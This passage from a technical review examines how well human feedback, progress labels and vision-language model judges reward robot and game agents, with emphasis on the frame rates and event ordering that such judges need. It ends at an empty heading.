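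The team also trained an agent on the scripted tasks' own rewards. It did well on those tasks but poorly on 162 scenarios from real interactions, where people judged its success. The agent trained on raters' marks beat the imitation agent on these scenarios too. For open-ended requests, a reward learned from people was therefore more useful than one that software could calculate exactly.

In live tests, people gave the agent an average of 3.5 instructions in five minutes and then judged the interaction. The agent succeeded 89% of the time. The paper reports this as 93% of the human success rate in one place and 92% in another. The agent improved more at tasks that involved movement than at answering questions.

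A second round of feedback improved the agent further on at least one task, building towers. The team collected and marked 55,000 tower-building episodes from the imitation agent and trained an improved agent. They then did the same with 66,000 episodes from the improved agent, and the resulting agent scored higher than people on the tower tests.

The team also tried training a reward model to predict the marks directly. At every step it estimated the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark, then sampled one of the three as the reward. The resulting agent beat the imitation agent but did significantly worse than the one trained with the inter-temporal method. One likely reason is that a rater may click slightly before or after the decisive moment, and a model that predicts marks step by step has to match that offset. The inter-temporal loss only requires the mark to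 fall between the two moments it compares.

None of these tests included an agent trained on comparisons between clips or whole episodes. The tests show that marks within an episode are enough to produce a good agent, but not that marks work better than comparisons.

### What marks within one episode cannot express

Suppose two agents both put the duck on the shelf, one securely and the other near the edge. A rater could give both recordings the same positive marks, and training never pairs moments from different episodes. The reward model produces utilities for both recordings, but no rater's judgement supports using the difference to say which of the two was better overall. That would require a direct comparison, such as raters make between two robot recordings of the same task.

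The trained agent finished tasks faster than the imitation agent, but this doesn't show that raters preferred speed. Training used a discount factor of 0.96 per step, so a reward 50 steps away counted for only 13% of its value, which alone encourages an agent to finish quickly.

Every mark also counts equally. Knocking over a lamp and putting the duck on the wrong shelf each get one negative mark, even if the setter cares much more about the shelf. The size of a change in utility mainly reflects how predictably raters mark that kind of moment, and only indirectly how much the moment matters.

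The team was mainly concerned about long-term consequences. Raters find it easier to judge what has just happened, so an agent may learn to avoid any action that people often mark as a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, an agent could learn not to take apart a badly built tower, even when it has to do so before rebuilding it. The team suggested collecting judgements about longer interactions, but each judgement would again provide only one label for a lot of footage.

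### Labelling every stretch as progress, regress or no change

A rater who places no mark may have seen nothing important or may not have bothered, and the inter-temporal loss treats both cases as no change. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead had annotators label every stretch of a robot recording as +1 for progress, −1 for regress or 0 for no change. The robot had to pull one towel from a pile, flatten it, fold it in four steps and put it in a box within two minutes.

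The usual alternative was to have people mark where each subtask begins and ends. *SARM* (2025) used such boundaries because elapsed time is a poor measure of progress. If progress is measured by time alone, a fully flattened shirt can count as anything from 20% to 80% of the way through a folding task, depending on how fast the robot worked. With boundaries, the flattened shirt always gets the same value. But *SARM* assumed that progress rises steadily between boundaries, so a robot that crumples the shirt halfway through a subtask still appears to be making progress.

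In a study with five annotators, Mao and colleagues found that a person could label 250 samples in an eight-hour shift using the three labels, compared with 100 when marking subtask boundaries. That is just under two minutes per sample instead of nearly five. They then trained a reward model on the human labels and used it to label other recordings.

The reward model's outputs determined how much each stretch of the recordings counted when the robot learned to imitate them. Plain imitation succeeded in 62.1% of attempts, and imitation weighted by the *SARM* reward model succeeded in 78.5%. With the three-way labels and the same weighting method, success rose to 92.3%, and to 99.4% with a new weighting method. The labels may not account for all of the gain from 78.5% to 92.3%, because the two reward models also differed in design. The test covered only one task.

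One of the paper's examples shows the short-sightedness that worried the DeepMind team. At 69 seconds in one recording, the robot adjusted the towel's edge to prepare for the last fold. This was necessary, but it temporarily made the towel less neat, and the reward model classified it as regress. The high success rate suggests such cases did little harm here, perhaps because the setbacks were brief.

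The speed advantage may not carry over to other projects. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, had 12 annotators label 100 robot recordings and measured the time per minute of video:

| What annotators provided | Minutes of work per minute of video | Share accepted without revision |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask boundaries | 1.1 | 96% |
| Stretches of poor or failed action | 1.4 | 90% |
| Both | 1.5 | 90% |
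| Numerical progress scores | 2.6 | 76% |

In *Grana*, marking boundaries was the fastest option. Annotators who labelled the quality of the action had to find where each bad stretch started and ended, whereas Mao and colleagues describe their labels as a way to avoid locating exact boundaries. This may explain why the two studies found opposite results, though their tasks and labelling tools also differed. Both studies support asking for simple categories. In *Grana*, numerical scores took longest and needed the most correction.

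Cao and colleagues also point out that adding up labels of +1, 0 and −1 can misjudge the size of a setback. Suppose a robot has finished six of nine steps in assembling a model aeroplane and drops a screw just before inserting it. It has lost nearly all its work on the seventh step but none on the first six. The sum falls by one for each stretch of regress, so dropping the screw barely lowers it, while a long struggle afterwards could cancel steps that remain complete. They therefore combined step boundaries with labels for poor action, which took only slightly longer than the labels alone.

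Gu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressFlip*, trained only on the direction of a failure because its size is unknown. The marks came from human takeovers like those in the DeepMind episodes. The stretch of a subtask before a person takes over counts as failure and the stretch afterwards as recovery, so nobody has to annotate the recording. For the failure, the loss only requires the predicted progress to be below a small negative number, because the robot may have been stuck, taken a detour or undone its work. On a 21-stage table-clearing task, the robot succeeded in 90% of attempts, against 6.7% for plain imitation. Part of the gain may come from the extra weight the method gives difficult stages.

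Models used to label progress have more trouble detecting when it falls than when it rises. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,244 stretches of robot recordings that people had labelled as rising or falling progress, using frames sampled once per second. The best F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92 for rising progress and 0.63 for falling progress. Both scores came from versions of Robo-Dopamine, a reward model built for robots. When general-purpose models compared neighbouring frames, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 29% of the falling moments and GPT-5.4 recognised 15%.

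Earlier footage can make a large difference. When the meaning of an action depended on what the robot had already done, a version of Robo-Dopamine that compares two frames detected 41% of the falling moments. RoboMeter, another robot reward model, takes in a sequence of frames and detected 90%. Cao and colleagues tested a newer general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, but they measured its error in estimating overall progress rather than how often it detected setbacks.

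## Brief events and the frame rate a judge needs

A judge that receives one frame per second may never see the moment that should decide a comparison. Suppose an event lasts d seconds and software takes a frame every T seconds, starting at a random point. If d is shorter than T, the probability that a frame catches the event is

P(caught) = d / T

If d is as long as T or longer, at least one frame always catches it.

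Suppose a zombie hits the agent in the ten-minute Minecraft recording and the blow is visible for half a second. A judge that sees one frame per second has a 50% chance of catching it. If the judge receives only eight frames, they are 75 seconds apart and the chance drops to 1 in 150. Even the three seconds of chopping a log would have only a 4% chance of appearing in those eight frames.

One frame is often not enough. A picture of a half-open door doesn't show whether the door is opening or closing, so the judge needs at least two frames of the movement. The probability that at least k frames fall within the event is d/T − (k − 1), or 0 if that is negative and 1 if it is more than 1. For a half-second event this gives:

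| Frames per second | At least one frame | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Repeated events are even harder to sample correctly. A wheel that makes three quarters of a turn clockwise between two frames looks exactly like one that makes a quarter turn anticlockwise. A light that flashes once a second can look permanently on or off at one frame per second. To count flashes, a judge needs a frame in every flash and another in every gap. If each flash and each gap lasts a quarter of a second, that takes four frames per second.

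Counting also fails if the sampled frames miss one event. If a video contains three separate half-second events at unrelated times, sampling one frame per second catches all three only 12.5% of the time.

### A test made of brief events

In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 34 vision-language models on 1,000 questions about brief events in videos of sport, games, animals, factory work and computer screens. The annotators chose each event before writing a question about it, and they rejected questions that a viewer could answer without seeing the event. In one game clip, an ammunition counter fell from 30 to 27, which revealed that a character had thrown three weapons. The annotators masked the counter, much as Christiano and colleagues had covered the score in Atari games.

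The researchers timed the 609 events needed to answer 300 of the questions. The median event lasted 0.54 seconds, and 87.7% lasted one second or less. Half of the questions depended on two or more events.

People answered 84.3% of a sample of the questions correctly. The best model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6%. At one frame per second, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 20.4%. The test was slightly harder for the models because they had to answer each multiple-choice question correctly several times with the options reordered, four times for a question with four options. But only 236 questions were multiple-choice, so this can't account for most of the gap.

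The score also depends on how a model receives the video. Seed-2.0-Pro scored 39.6% with ByteDance's own video processing, but only 24.0% when Liu and colleagues gave it still frames at one per second, with a maximum of 64. Under the same change, the score of Seed-2.0-Lite, a smaller model in the same family, rose slightly, and it then scored higher than Pro.

Some wrong answers were plausible explanations based on the aftermath. In one video, lightning strikes a tree, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that a tornado's strong winds had caused the damage. A model judge that makes this kind of mistake could convincingly justify a preference by citing something that never happened.

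### Raising the frame rate

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with four models at higher frame rates:

| Model | 1 per second | 5 per second | 8 per second | 16 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 36.2% | 37.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.6% | 27.1% |

The two Gemini models gained about 10 points between one and five frames per second and almost nothing after that. This is consistent with the events' length, since at five frames per second an event of median length gets two or three frames, which is often enough to show a direction or a change.

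The figures for the Qwen models are harder to interpret because these models received at most 128 frames per video. At 16 frames per second, 128 frames cover eight seconds, and about half of the videos were longer. For those videos, the software spread the 128 frames over the whole length, so the actual rate was below 16 frames per second.

A second comparison avoided this problem by using only videos short enough to need no thinning. When the frame rate increased from one to eight frames per second, GPT-5.4's score rose from 17.1% to 31.8% and Qwen3.6-27B's from 24.5% to 32.0%. Qwen3.5-27B's score hardly changed, and InternVL3.5-30B, another open model, did slightly worse. So whether extra frames help depends a good deal on the model.

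### Enough evidence and still the wrong answer

To find out how many errors came from missing frames, two annotators looked at the exact frames each model had received for the 300 timed questions. They decided whether those frames contained enough evidence for the correct answer.

| Model | Frames per second | Questions with enough evidence | Correct on those questions | Correct on all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
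| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 65 | 38.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 253 | 35.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | 69 | 31.9% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8 | 291 | 31.6% | 30.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1 | 69 | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 | 278 | 25.5% | 25.3% |

At one frame per second, fewer than a quarter of the questions had enough evidence. At eight frames per second, nearly all did for the two open models in the table, yet those models still got about seven in ten wrong. The annotators knew the correct answers when they checked the frames, which may have made the evidence look clearer than it was. But missing evidence could explain the results only if the annotators had wrongly judged the evidence sufficient for most of the questions.

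At one frame per second, the models also got 20% to 24% of questions right when the frames showed none of the necessary evidence. They scored only 8 to 15 points higher on questions where the frames showed enough evidence, although those questions may have differed in other ways. In a more direct test, the researchers deleted the frames that showed the event. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 30.7% to 15.7%, so about half of its correct answers did not require those frames.

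Another test kept all the frames but shuffled them. Qwen3.6-27B's overall score fell from 27.3% to 19.4%, and its score on counting questions fell from 21.4% to 11.0%. Its score on whether something had happened did not fall, because a single frame can be enough to tell, regardless of the order. Models therefore use the order of frames to some extent, and order matters even more for tasks where the agent must do things in a particular sequence.

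Models were particularly poor at locating events in time. Liu and colleagues asked three open models for the start and end of each event that supported their answer. At least one sampled frame fell inside about 97% of the events, but the models located all the necessary events for no more than 10% of the questions. When they did, their accuracy was 13 to 16 percentage points higher.

### Longer videos

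Accuracy fell as the videos got longer. Seed-2.0-Pro scored over 41% on videos shorter than 20 seconds, 33.7% on those between 20 and 60 seconds, and 4.8% on those longer than three minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at eight frames per second, also scored 4.8% on the longest videos, and Qwen3.5-27B scored zero. That group had only 21 videos, so 4.8% means one correct answer.

For Qwen3.5-27B, the limit of 128 frames explains part of the decline. Over three minutes, 128 frames amount to 0.7 per second, so a half-second event has a 36% chance of appearing in a frame. In the longest video, which lasted 560 seconds, the chance was 11%. Seed-2.0-Pro and Gemini used their providers' own video processing, so it is less clear how many frames they used. The questions about longer videos may also have been harder.

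Liu and colleagues compared 64 evenly spaced frames with 64 frames chosen by each of two methods that look for images related to the question. Neither method consistently improved accuracy, and both caught fewer of the necessary events than even spacing did.

### Events that leave a trace

*The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated videos because real videos differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why a model fails on one and not another. Each video lasted 24 seconds and contained 0 to 12 events, at rates from one every two seconds to four per second. The researchers made ten versions of each combination, 2,190 videos in all, and recorded the exact time of every event.

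The three tasks were to count how many times a ball hit a wall, an object blinked, or a diagram changed state. Gemini 3.6 Flash received the videos at about one frame per second. The researchers called its counting reliable up to a given number if it was right on at least eight of the ten videos for that number and for every smaller number.

| Task | What remains visible afterwards | Correct counts | Reliable counting |
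|---|---|---|---|
| State changes | The new state, until the next change | 37.1% | Up to 12 events, at one per second or slower |
| Ball hitting walls | The ball's new direction | 19.6% | Up to 10 events, at one every two seconds |
| Blinks | Nothing | 6.4% | None |

The results for state changes closely follow the sampling arithmetic. At one change per second, each state lasts a full second, so one frame per second catches every state. At 1.5 changes per second, each state lasts 0.67 seconds and has a 67% chance of appearing in a frame. The reliable limit fell from 12 changes to two at the faster rate.

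A judge can see a blink only if a frame captures it. A bounce is easier to catch than a blink because the ball keeps its new direction, but the judge needs more than one frame to see which way it is moving. The tasks also look different, so how long an event stays visible may not be the only reason for the gap between them.

The same distinction applies to recordings of agents. A block that an agent places in a wall stays there, so a frame taken minutes later can show it, but a zombie's blow or a near fall from the roof may leave no trace in later frames. A low frame rate can therefore be good enough for judging the finished house but useless for judging how carefully the agent built it.

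### Right counts with the wrong times

Baskar and colleagues then gave Gemini 3.6 Flash four frames per second of the bouncing-ball videos. The share of correct counts rose from 19.6% to 29.3%. But the model also had to list the time of each bounce, and the F1 score for matching those times to the real ones fell from 0.37 to 0.04. The researchers concluded that extra frames can improve the final answer even when the model hasn't recovered the events.

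However, the researchers also changed how the model received the video. In the original test, Gemini took in a video file through its usual interface. In the denser test, it received a sequence of still images and a prompt that stated the frame rate but gave no time for each image. If the images had no times attached, the model had to count them to work out when each bounce happened.

Several details suggest that this change explains much of the mismatch:

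- The model listed about as many bounces as before, relative to the real number (0.72 instead of 0.71). It had not stopped reporting bounces, but the times were wrong.
- Only 4.7% of the listed times matched a real bounce. By a rough calculation, times scattered at random over the 24 seconds would match about 15% of the time. A result worse than chance points to a consistent error in the times, or to a problem in how software read them from the answers.
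- When the researchers supplied three still images around each real bounce, correct counts rose to 68.6%, but the F1 score for the times was only 0.10.

Still images don't always cause this problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received still images in every test, and its F1 score for event times, averaged over blinks and state changes, was 0.64 at one frame per second and 0.61 at two. The share of its counts that were correct rose from 21.9% to 34.9% between the same two rates. The problem may therefore come from how Gemini assigned times to still images in this set-up, although the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol don't cover the bouncing ball.

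Comparing Gemini's event times for a video file and for still images at the same frame rate would settle the question. Baskar and colleagues ran Gemini on still images at one frame per second, but they report event times only for the four-frame version, so the low match is weak evidence that the correct counts were lucky guesses. The rise from 19.6% to 29.3% has the same weakness because it also combines a higher frame rate with a different kind of input.

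The test with three images per bounce shows that Gemini also has trouble counting events when it doesn't have to search for them. It was almost always right with up to five bounces, but right only 57% of the time with eight and almost never with ten or more.

Showing only the key moments can also remove necessary context. On the state-change task, showing Gemini only images from around each change reduced its correct counts from about 37% to 6%. The researchers suggest the model needed the frames between changes to follow the sequence of states. But Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 26.6% to 69.4% with the same kind of images, so this effect also varies between models.

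### Two tests that disagree about frame rate

*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to what a reward model does. The researchers had model judges rate 800 AI-generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects. Each judge scored every video from 1 to 5 on physical realism and, separately, on how well it followed its instruction. The researchers measured the correlation between these scores and human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking and spacing.

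*FastBench* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 306 questions about fast events in real videos, such as how often a kingfisher flapped its wings or which way a disc was spinning. The video arrived one second at a time, and the model had to decide when it had seen enough to answer. Answers given too early or too late scored zero.

| Frames per second | GPT-5.5 on RoboJudge (correlation) | Qwen3.5-9B on RoboJudge (correlation) | Qwen3-VL-8B on FastBench (score) |
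|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.363 | 32.9% |
| 4 | 0.618 | 0.401 | 38.6% |
| 8 | 0.620 | No further gain | 40.5% |
| 16 | Not tested | Not tested | 43.8% |
| 24 | Not tested | Not tested | 44.6% |
| 30 | Not tested | Not tested | 42.1% |

GPT-5.5 did not improve with four times as many frames, while Qwen3-VL-8B kept improving up to 24 frames per second. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 11.7 points in total, 7.6 of them between two and eight frames per second, the range that Ma and colleagues also tested.

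One reason for the disagreement is how Hu and colleagues chose their questions. A model wrote 16,702 candidate questions, and the researchers discarded those it could answer at two frames per second. Human experts later removed any others that did not need a higher rate. The remaining questions were bound to be hard at two frames per second, so some gain at higher rates was almost guaranteed. Ma and colleagues did not select videos this way.

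The frame rate a judge needs probably also depends on how long the event lasts. Many of the faults in the RoboJudge videos stay visible for a long time. In one, a refrigerator door remains closed when the task was to open it, and in another a bottle ends up beside the pad it should stand on. Two frames per second are enough to show these faults, but a wing beat or the moment of a collision lasts only a fraction of a second and can fall between frames.

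Comparisons within each study support this explanation, because the model stays the same and only the kind of event changes. In *The Low-Frequency Trap*, switching from video at one frame per second to still images at four per second raised Gemini's correct counts by about 10 points for bounces but only about 4 points for state changes. In *FastBench*, increasing the frame rate from 2 to 24 frames per second added 13.7 points on questions about tracking motion and 6.9 points on questions about recognising objects and text. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on only about 30 questions.

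GPT-5.4, the predecessor of GPT-5.5, gained almost 15 points on the short *Moment-Video* clips when the frame rate rose from one to eight frames per second. This suggests that its maker's design did not simply prevent GPT-5.5 from using extra frames. But the GPT-5.4 comparison started from a lower rate, and some of the gain may have come between one and two frames per second.

The event explanation does not fit the results for physical realism well. Physical realism should include brief faults, such as a gripper passing through an object for an instant, yet GPT-5.5's correlation on realism was 0.48 at two frames per second, 0.49 at four and 0.48 at eight. Perhaps such faults were rare or too small to change a score. Or GPT-5.5 may have been shown the faults and missed them, as models often did with brief events in *Moment-Video*. In one example, GPT-5.5 missed duplicated stickers and extra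 hands that a viewer can see in still frames.

The frame limit may also have hidden a difference between four and eight frames per second. In their main tests, Ma and colleagues allowed at most 32 frames per video. If the same limit applied when they varied the frame rate, any video longer than eight seconds would have produced 32 frames at both rates. Sorting the RoboJudge videos by how long the decisive fault stayed visible would test the event explanation directly, but the paper does not report this comparison.

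### Why the highest rate was not the best

The drop from 24 to 30 frames per second in *FastBench* is related to how much video the models can keep in memory. Hu and colleagues gave every model room for 120 full-size frames, which cover a minute of video at two frames per second, five seconds at 24 and four seconds at 30. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 46.2% at 24 frames per second to 37.5% at 30 on questions about something that had already happened, but it did not fall on questions about what was happening at that moment. The best frame rate therefore depends partly on the 120-frame limit, and might change if the limit were higher.

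Hu and colleagues also tested a method, ProactiveFrame, that let the model request a higher frame rate for the next second of video and return to the lower rate when the action ended. The method kept older high-frame-rate footage in memory at two frames per second. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 32.9% to 38.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 50.7% to 52.2%.

When human annotators chose the moments for the higher frame rate, the scores were 40.7% and 57.5%. Gemini in particular lost much of the possible benefit because it was poor at choosing when to use the higher rate. Judging a finished recording is easier than watching live because the judge can return to footage it skipped instead of predicting what will matter, though this uses more visual tokens.

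### What this means for preference judgements

*Moment-Video*, *FastBench* and *The Low-Frequency Trap* mainly test whether a model can tell what happened in a video. A preference judge has to decide which recording is better, and it can often do that without seeing every event. If one Minecraft agent finishes a house and another leaves a heap of planks, a few frames near the end are enough to choose between them. Seed-2.0-Pro's score of 39.6% on questions chosen because they depend on brief events therefore doesn't estimate how often it would choose the wrong recording.

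A judge can miscount events and still prefer the better agent. Suppose one agent hits a target eight times and another hits it three times, and the judge has a 50% chance of noticing each hit. The judge will count more hits for the better agent 89% of the time, the same number for both 8% of the time, and more for the worse agent 3% of the time.

A single brief mistake is a harder case. Suppose two agents build equally good houses, but a zombie hits one agent and the blow is visible for half a second. The judge prefers the other agent's recording if it sees the blow and guesses if it doesn't.

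| Frames the judge receives | Chance of seeing the blow | Correct preferences | Difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per second | 50% | 75% | 1.10 |
| Eight in ten minutes | 0.7% | 50.3% | 0.01 |

At one frame per second, the labels are noisy but useful. About 16 pairs would make the preference stand out from chance by two standard errors. With eight frames per recording, it would take about 90,000 pairs. The reward model may receive every frame even if the judge does not, so it could learn to penalise the blow despite the noise in the labels, but only if there are enough of them.

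This calculation assumes that the judge misses events at random. Errors in interpreting visible events may be more regular. If a model judge always mistakes a collision for a gentle touch, more labels will only reinforce the mistake in the reward model, and the agent will not learn to avoid collisions. The *Moment-Video* audit suggests that such misinterpretations are common, but it did not test whether they change preferences.

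*RoboJudge* does measure judgement, and training made far more difference there than frame rate. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 12,351 videos with scores that people had checked. Training raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.401 to 0.719, while going from two to four frames per second raised the untrained model's correlation by 0.038. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best general-purpose model tested, reached 0.630. These were ratings of single generated videos, though, and extra frames might affect comparisons between two recordings of an agent differently. None of the four studies tested GPT-6 Astra or a later model.

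Hu and colleagues describe FPS-Bench, another 2026 benchmark, whose annotators find the lowest frame rate at which a person can still verify the answer to a question. A similar method could be used to choose a frame rate for preference judgements. People would compare the same pairs of recordings at lower and lower frame rates until their choices began to change. The last rate before the change would still preserve the evidence needed for that particular task. A separate test would have to establish whether the model judge uses that evidence.

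## Household and Minecraft tasks where the order of steps matters

Two episodes can end in the same state after very different behaviour. *Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) includes a video of a gripper dropping a ceramic bowl into a storage box. The bowl lands on its side, bounces and comes to rest upright, so the last frame looks much like the end of a careful attempt. Similarly, one Minecraft agent may build its house with wood from trees and another with planks torn from a village out of view.

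An outcome judgement depends only on an episode's final state, while a process judgement also depends on how the agent reached that state, including the order of its steps.

ViSTa, the dataset that Wybitul and colleagues built to test process judgements, includes two videos that show the same three actions in a different order. In one, the agent puts a fork in a sink, turns on the water and picks the fork up again. In the other, it picks up the fork, puts it back in the sink and then turns on the water. A viewer could tell these two apart from the last frame, because the fork ends up in the agent's hand in the first and in the sink in the second. But a last frame of a fork lying under running water doesn't show whether the fork went in before or after somebody turned on the tap.

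Models now judge outcomes well. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a vision-language model to decide whether a robot had completed its task, mainly from ten frames of the attempt. On 268 new recordings of a type of robot seen in training, the model's accuracy averaged 95.2% over successes and failures.

A success check can be correct and still miss harm done during the task. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, describe a robot that has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is leaning on the can. The robot moves the can, the bottle falls, and an ordinary success check passes the episode because the can is on the plate. Their safety rule for such cases depends on the order of steps, so the robot fails if it starts to move the can before it has made the bottle safe. They report success and safety separately, and found that the four robot control models they tested often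 completed a task while breaking a safety rule. Their software reads positions and contacts directly from the simulator, but a judge watching a video has to work these out from the frames.

### Rewards from a single image

Some model judges can only judge outcomes, because they receive one image at a time. CLIP, a model from 2021, converts an image or a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, and its training gives matching images and texts similar vectors. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity as a reward:

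R(s) = (g · v(s)) / (|g| |v(s)|)

Here g is the vector for a description such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and v(s) is the vector for a picture of the current state s. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is highest when they point the same way.

A simulated humanoid trained on this reward learned to kneel, stand up, raise its arms, do the splits and sit in a lotus position, each with a 100% success rate. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. It learned to kneel only when the reward came from the largest of four CLIP models.

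All eight tasks are poses, which a single picture can show. The method can't reward a sequence, because the rewards over an episode add up to R(s₁) + R(s₂) + … + R(s_T), and this sum stays the same if the states come in a different order. *Subgoals as Compass* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid that has to kneel, crouch and then rise to get up from the floor. A single similarity score for "standing upright" doesn't distinguish progress through these stages. Rocamonde and colleagues suggested giving the reward model videos instead of images, and ViSTa tests whether models can judge sequences that way.

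### Eight levels of difficulty

ViSTa contains more than 4,000 videos with step-by-step descriptions. Over 3,000 show a virtual home, and software assembled most of these from clips in an existing dataset. The researchers filmed another 923 in the real world and took 200 more, of doors opening or closing, from a public collection. A further 53 show Minecraft sequences, such as breaking a tree and then making sticks. Some of the real videos are deliberately deceptive. In one group, a person either pins two pieces of fabric together or only seems to, for instance by sliding the pin underneath.

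The level of a video is its number of actions, from one to eight. In each problem, a model receives a video and scores several descriptions, and the description with the highest score counts as its answer. From level 2 upwards there are two kinds of problem:

- General problems usually have nine videos: an original and eight variations, which share some or none of its opening steps and then continue differently.
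- Permutation problems have three videos that show the same actions in different orders, or two videos at level 2.

Wybitul and colleagues tested three models, which received the videos in different ways:

| Model | Frames | How it scored a description |
|---|---|---|
| ViCLIP | 8 | Compared one vector for the whole video with the description's vector |
| CLIP | 32 | Compared the average of 32 separate image vectors with the description's vector |
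| GPT-4o | 16 | Described the frames, summarised them, then scored how well the summary matched |

GPT-4o scored the household videos in a second conversation that contained its frame descriptions but not the frames, so it could not recover an action that a description had left out.

CLIP, ViCLIP and GPT-4o all recognised objects well. CLIP and ViCLIP had more trouble with properties, such as whether a lamp was on, and recognised actions poorly. GPT-4o was better at actions but struggled with complicated ones like heating food, which involves putting it in a microwave, turning the microwave on, waiting and taking the food out.

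Permutation problems, which test the order of steps, were harder still. CLIP and ViCLIP did barely better on them than a program that always gives the same answer. GPT-4o did better, but its score began to fall beyond four steps and was about half its starting level at eight.

Trouble with order may not explain all of that drop in scores. With sixteen frames per video, each action gets four frames in a four-step video but only two in an eight-step video. The virtual-home videos also contain small jumps where software joined clips from different recordings, and longer videos have more joins. Scores fell little with length in the real-world videos, which have no such joins, but those scores varied too widely to support a firm conclusion.

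### A good score without following the order

CLIP's results on the general problems are the most useful part of the study, because CLIP could not have used order at all. Its vector for a video was

v = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₃₂) / 32

and an average is the same whatever order its terms come in. Playing a video backwards would have produced the same vector. Yet CLIP did well on general problems, and its score held up from two steps to eight.

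CLIP could do this because the descriptions in a general problem mention different objects and actions. If only one description includes a banana, a single frame showing a banana is enough to pick the right description. CLIP's score on these problems rose when it received more frames, which makes sense if it was recognising things in individual pictures.

A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a judge followed the sequence. To show that it did, researchers need recordings that differ only in order, or they need to compare the judge's score with that of an order-blind judge like this one on the same test.

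Even in permutation problems, single frames may contain clues. In the fork example, only one video shows the agent lifting the fork while the water is running. Such clues helped CLIP little, but they might help a stronger image model more.

### Criticising robots that succeeded

Guan and colleagues tested open-ended judgements of how a task is carried out. They collected 175 short videos of 51 household tasks, mostly by having a person imitate a robot with a hand-held grabber. Every attempt reached its goal, but many did so in an undesirable way, such as spilling juice or bumping into a pot. The researchers grouped the videos into 114 test cases, each with faulty attempts and a good one. In January 2024, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4V up to 30 frames from a video and asked it to list anything undesirable.

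In a second test, people told GPT-4V which of the events it had criticised never happened, and it revised its list.

| | GPT-4V alone | After correction by people |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of the known faults it found) | 69% | 63% |
| Precision (share of its criticisms that were valid) | 62% | 98% |
| Faulty videos in which it reported a fault | 93% | 78% |
| Good videos in which it reported no fault | 6% | 98% |

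On its own, GPT-4V found fault with almost every video. Its accuracy at detecting whether a video contained a fault, averaged over good and faulty videos, was 50%, no better than chance. Of its 262 criticisms, 116 included something that was not in the video. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which could take in only 16 frames, passed 72% of the good videos but found only 18% of the known faults.

The corrected figures show what GPT-4V could do with perfect information about which events happened, but not whether software could supply that information.

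GPT-4V did much better at choosing between two videos, preferring the good attempt to the faulty one 96% of the time. But when both videos were good (one was a mirror image of the other), it called them equal only 4% of the time, and it never gave a correct answer for two videos with the same fault. Its explanations described one video as perfect and the other as flawed. These pairs should count as ties in the 2017 training loop, but GPT-4V's answers would turn them into preferences based on flaws that did not exist.

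Most of the faults in these videos involve force, contact or spills, so the study provides little evidence about order. One exception was a test in which a real robot lifted a spoon out of a jar of pasta sauce and should have waited for the sauce to drip back into the jar before moving the spoon away. GPT-4V's feedback mentioned the sauce on the counter but not the skipped wait. The robot's control program then tried a different route and still did not wait.

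### Following the usual order instead of the video

A model can also give the right order without using the video, because it has learned how such activities normally go. In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested for this by rearranging the events in instructional videos. One video shows someone arranging stones and pine needles, lighting the needles and looking at the ashes. GPT-4o put these events in the right order, but it gave the same answer after the researchers swapped the first and last events.

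On one of their two sets of videos, GPT-4o ordered 41% of the originals correctly but only 2% of the rearranged versions. It gave the same answer both times for 80% of the videos it got right before the change and wrong afterwards. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure was 93%. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) uses a similar trap, including the usual procedure among the answer choices.

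Assuming that steps happened in their normal order is particularly harmful when judging agents, because it hides unusual mistakes. If a kitchen robot washes a knife before cutting raw chicken instead of afterwards, a judge that makes this assumption will credit the robot with good hygiene.

Ahn and colleagues also joined unrelated clips, so that no order was more plausible than another. With four events, GPT-4o put all of them in the right order 80% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 78%, close to people's 85%. With eight events, GPT-4o fell to 52% and Gemini to 59%, while people still managed 80%. Longer sequences were harder for these models, as they had been in ViSTa, even without a more plausible order to mislead them.

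### Newer models

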